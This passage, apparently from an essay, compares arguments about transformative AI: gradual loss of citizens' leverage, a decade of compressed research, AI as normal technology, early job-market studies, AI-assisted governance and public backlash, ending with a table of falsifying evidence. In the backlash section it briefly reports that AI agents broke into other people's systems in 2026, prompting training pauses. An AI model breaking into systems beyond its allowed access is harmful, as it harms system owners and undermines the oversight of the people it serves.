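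Workers can no longer put much pressure on the government to share its revenue. Before automation, a general strike would have cut off more than two-thirds of that revenue, and probably most of the rest as factories closed. Afterwards, it would threaten only about a fifth. The government also has less reason to pay for schools, because its income no longer depends on skilled workers. If AI also runs much of the police and army, fewer people could refuse an order to put down a protest.

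Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution does not fully solve this problem, because the state does not depend on citizens who live on its payments. Their closest real example is the "rentier state", which gets its income from oil or similar sources and can therefore ignore its citizens.

Norway is an obvious counterexample, since it has enormous oil revenues and remains a democracy. It was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a change in the source of the state's revenue. Pensioners are another counterexample. They pay little tax on wages and cannot strike, but politicians avoid offending them because they vote. Both examples weaken the fourth premise without refuting it. Norway still needs Norwegians to run its economy and its army, and pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day. No country has yet tested whether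 elections still constrain a government that needs hardly any of its citizens.

### A century of inventions in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, are more concerned about speed. Their argument can be put in three premises:

1. Once AI can do most research, the total amount of research effort will grow far faster than it does now.
2. A century's worth of technological progress will then take a decade or less, and some of it will be dangerous.
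3. People and institutions will not speed up nearly as much.

They conclude that societies will face many serious decisions in quick succession, with too little time to make them well.

The second premise rests on a standard economic model of research. Adding researchers brings diminishing returns, partly because they duplicate each other's work, so a tenfold increase in speed takes about 21.5 times as much effort. Ideas also get harder to find, so sustaining that speed requires research effort to grow by about 40 per cent a year instead of the usual 4 per cent, a further 29-fold increase over ten years. A century of progress in a decade therefore requires roughly 620 times as much research effort (21.5 × 1.4¹⁰). In MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it matches human effort, which is about ten-million-fold in a decade and far more than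 the model requires.

Thinking is only part of research, however. Drug trials take time, and laboratories need equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while medicine lags. This supports their claim about progress more than their claim about danger, since a century of new mathematics in a decade might threaten nobody, while a new weapon usually has to be built and tested. Hacking tools are the clearest exception, because developers can test them entirely on computers.

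In a thought experiment about how faster change would affect decisions, the century from 1925 to 2025 runs ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

Hazards would also overlap. Suppose a dangerous technology appears every ten years and governments take four years to restrict each one, as they did with CFCs. They spend 40 per cent of the time dealing with a new hazard. If one appears every year and each still takes four years, they are always dealing with four at once. Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026), in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, argue that slowness used to give societies a margin of error, which let them survive with inconsistent values and poor rules.

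### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such fears confuse what AI can do with how people use it. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. They separate three stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations adopt those products. Rapid progress in the first stage does not guarantee rapid progress in the last.

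Factories took about 40 years to get most of the benefit of electricity, because owners had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. American hospitals, for example, used a tool to predict sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, but an outside evaluation found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Such failures give hospitals good reason to test the next tool carefully. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides on the same work, Narayanan adds that testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful.

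They also expect people to keep control of AI systems, with more and more jobs consisting of directing and checking them. They recommend resilience against the remaining dangers. For example, email filters can stop a fraudulent message whichever AI model wrote it.

If adoption takes decades, the compression argument is much weaker, because inventions do little harm while nobody uses them. Kasirzadeh's argument is also weaker, since there is more time for repairs. The disempowerment argument is less affected, because Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual process, and a change that takes 40 years can still be permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against it depends on their prediction about human control, and competition could weaken that control, since a firm that checks everything works more slowly than one that doesn't.

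Their argument against drastic restrictions on AI also does not justify leaving it unregulated. A review in the law journal Jotwell points out that the argument does not extend to laws addressing present harms, such as deepfakes and job losses.

### The evidence so far

Studies seem to disagree about whether AI is already replacing workers on a large scale. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found that among Americans aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to employment in less exposed jobs. Employment of more experienced workers in the most exposed jobs held steady or grew. Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab compared the occupations of recent graduates with those of slightly older graduates in the same year, and found only a small divergence, which a general slowdown in hiring could explain.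 In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of workers in 11 exposed occupations to payroll records, and ruled out average effects of AI chatbots on pay or hours larger than 1 per cent.

These studies conflict less than they seem to, because employment can fall among young workers while the average barely changes. If workers under 26 make up a tenth of an occupation and their employment falls by 13 per cent, the occupation's total employment falls by only 1.3 per cent. All three studies also came out before the more capable agents of 2026. Employers may well have begun hiring fewer beginners in exposed jobs, though how much of that is due to AI is uncertain. None of the studies shows that AI has reduced workers' share of national income, which the disempowerment argument depends on.

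AI-led research gives MacAskill and Moorhouse their best evidence. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list recent results, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system, with draft repairs. They estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task may fall fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. They think a series of transformative changes is more likely than a single one, but write that the automation of AI research "has only just begun".

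The figures for manuscripts and security flaws come from OpenAI itself. The DeepMind report also describes AI converting a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. AI is clearly speeding up parts of research, especially mathematics and programming, but there is little sign yet that whole fields are advancing ten times faster or that new physical technologies are reaching the public sooner.

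So far, the job studies fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the wider economy, but research is changing faster than their comparison of AI to electricity would suggest. The evidence barely tests Kasirzadeh's or Kulveit's argument.

### Using AI to govern faster

Institutions might keep up by using AI themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for AI systems that check facts, forecast the effects of policies and help rivals negotiate. There is some evidence that this could work. In one experiment, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

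Better advice speeds up only part of the process, though. Suppose officials spend six months gathering evidence and drafting a new rule, and consultation, votes and court challenges take another 18. If AI makes the officials' work ten times faster, the rule still takes 18.6 months, down from 24. In 2020 the FDA held its advisory meeting on the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this may have been partly because the agency had to give 15 days' public notice. A legislature can shorten such notice periods for emergencies, and it would be sensible to decide in advance when to do so.

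The remedies also conflict. Public notice lets people object, and human officials can refuse to carry out an abusive order. A government that replaces both with AI will act faster but need its citizens less, which Kulveit and colleagues fear. It seems safer to use AI to gather evidence and find problems, and to leave decisions to people who are accountable for them.

### Accidents and public backlash

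Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit describe feedback that makes the decline worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, protests and new political movements. He also expects countries to diverge, because Europe, China and the United States have very different institutions. That would make a uniform global decline less likely.

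His objection is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for temporary recoveries, and to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss revolt but expect AI-equipped security forces to suppress it. But he is right that neither account gives much weight to organised resistance. Resistance began well before most people had lost anything. In 2026, AI companies paused training after their agents broke into other people's systems, and American voters passed dozens of measures against data centres.

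A backlash may still not be enough. The Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, did not stop mechanisation, and Jedlička considers current protests too small to halt the spread of AI. Strikes lose their power as employers become able to do without the strikers, so resistance is likely to work better early than late. A backlash also needs something to react to, such as a break-in that makes the news. A slow loss of political influence has no date and no obvious culprit, much like the harm from leaded petrol. A backlash can itself do damage. Jedlička imagines a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it.

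### What would count against each position

These positions are useful only if something could show them to be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a disappointing new model is weak evidence for their view, and their companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, criticises readers who came round to it because GPT-5 disappointed them. By the same reasoning, an impressive model is weak evidence against their view, since their main claim is about how quickly people adopt AI.

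| Position | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Harms accumulate until society collapses | Countries that rely heavily on AI keep recovering from blackouts, cyberattacks and financial shocks as quickly as before |
| People lose their leverage | Wages shrink to a small share of income in several democracies, but elections, courts and public services hold up for decades |
| Hazards arrive too fast | AI does most research, but dangerous new technologies appear no more often |
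| AI is a normal technology | Within a few years, most hospitals, courts and power companies let AI make important decisions without human checks |
| Institutions can keep up by using AI | Agencies that use AI extensively still take as long to get from a warning to a binding rule |
| Accidents and backlash will slow AI | Serious, well-publicised accidents lead only to brief pauses |

Some of these observations would come too late to be much use, especially those about leverage, because people would have to lose most of their leverage before anyone could see whether democracy survived. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest monitoring earlier signs, such as the share of GDP that AI produces and the share of major corporate decisions it makes. Governments do not routinely collect either figure, but they do publish labour's share of national income, so the first step from automation to lost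 leverage should be fairly easy to track.
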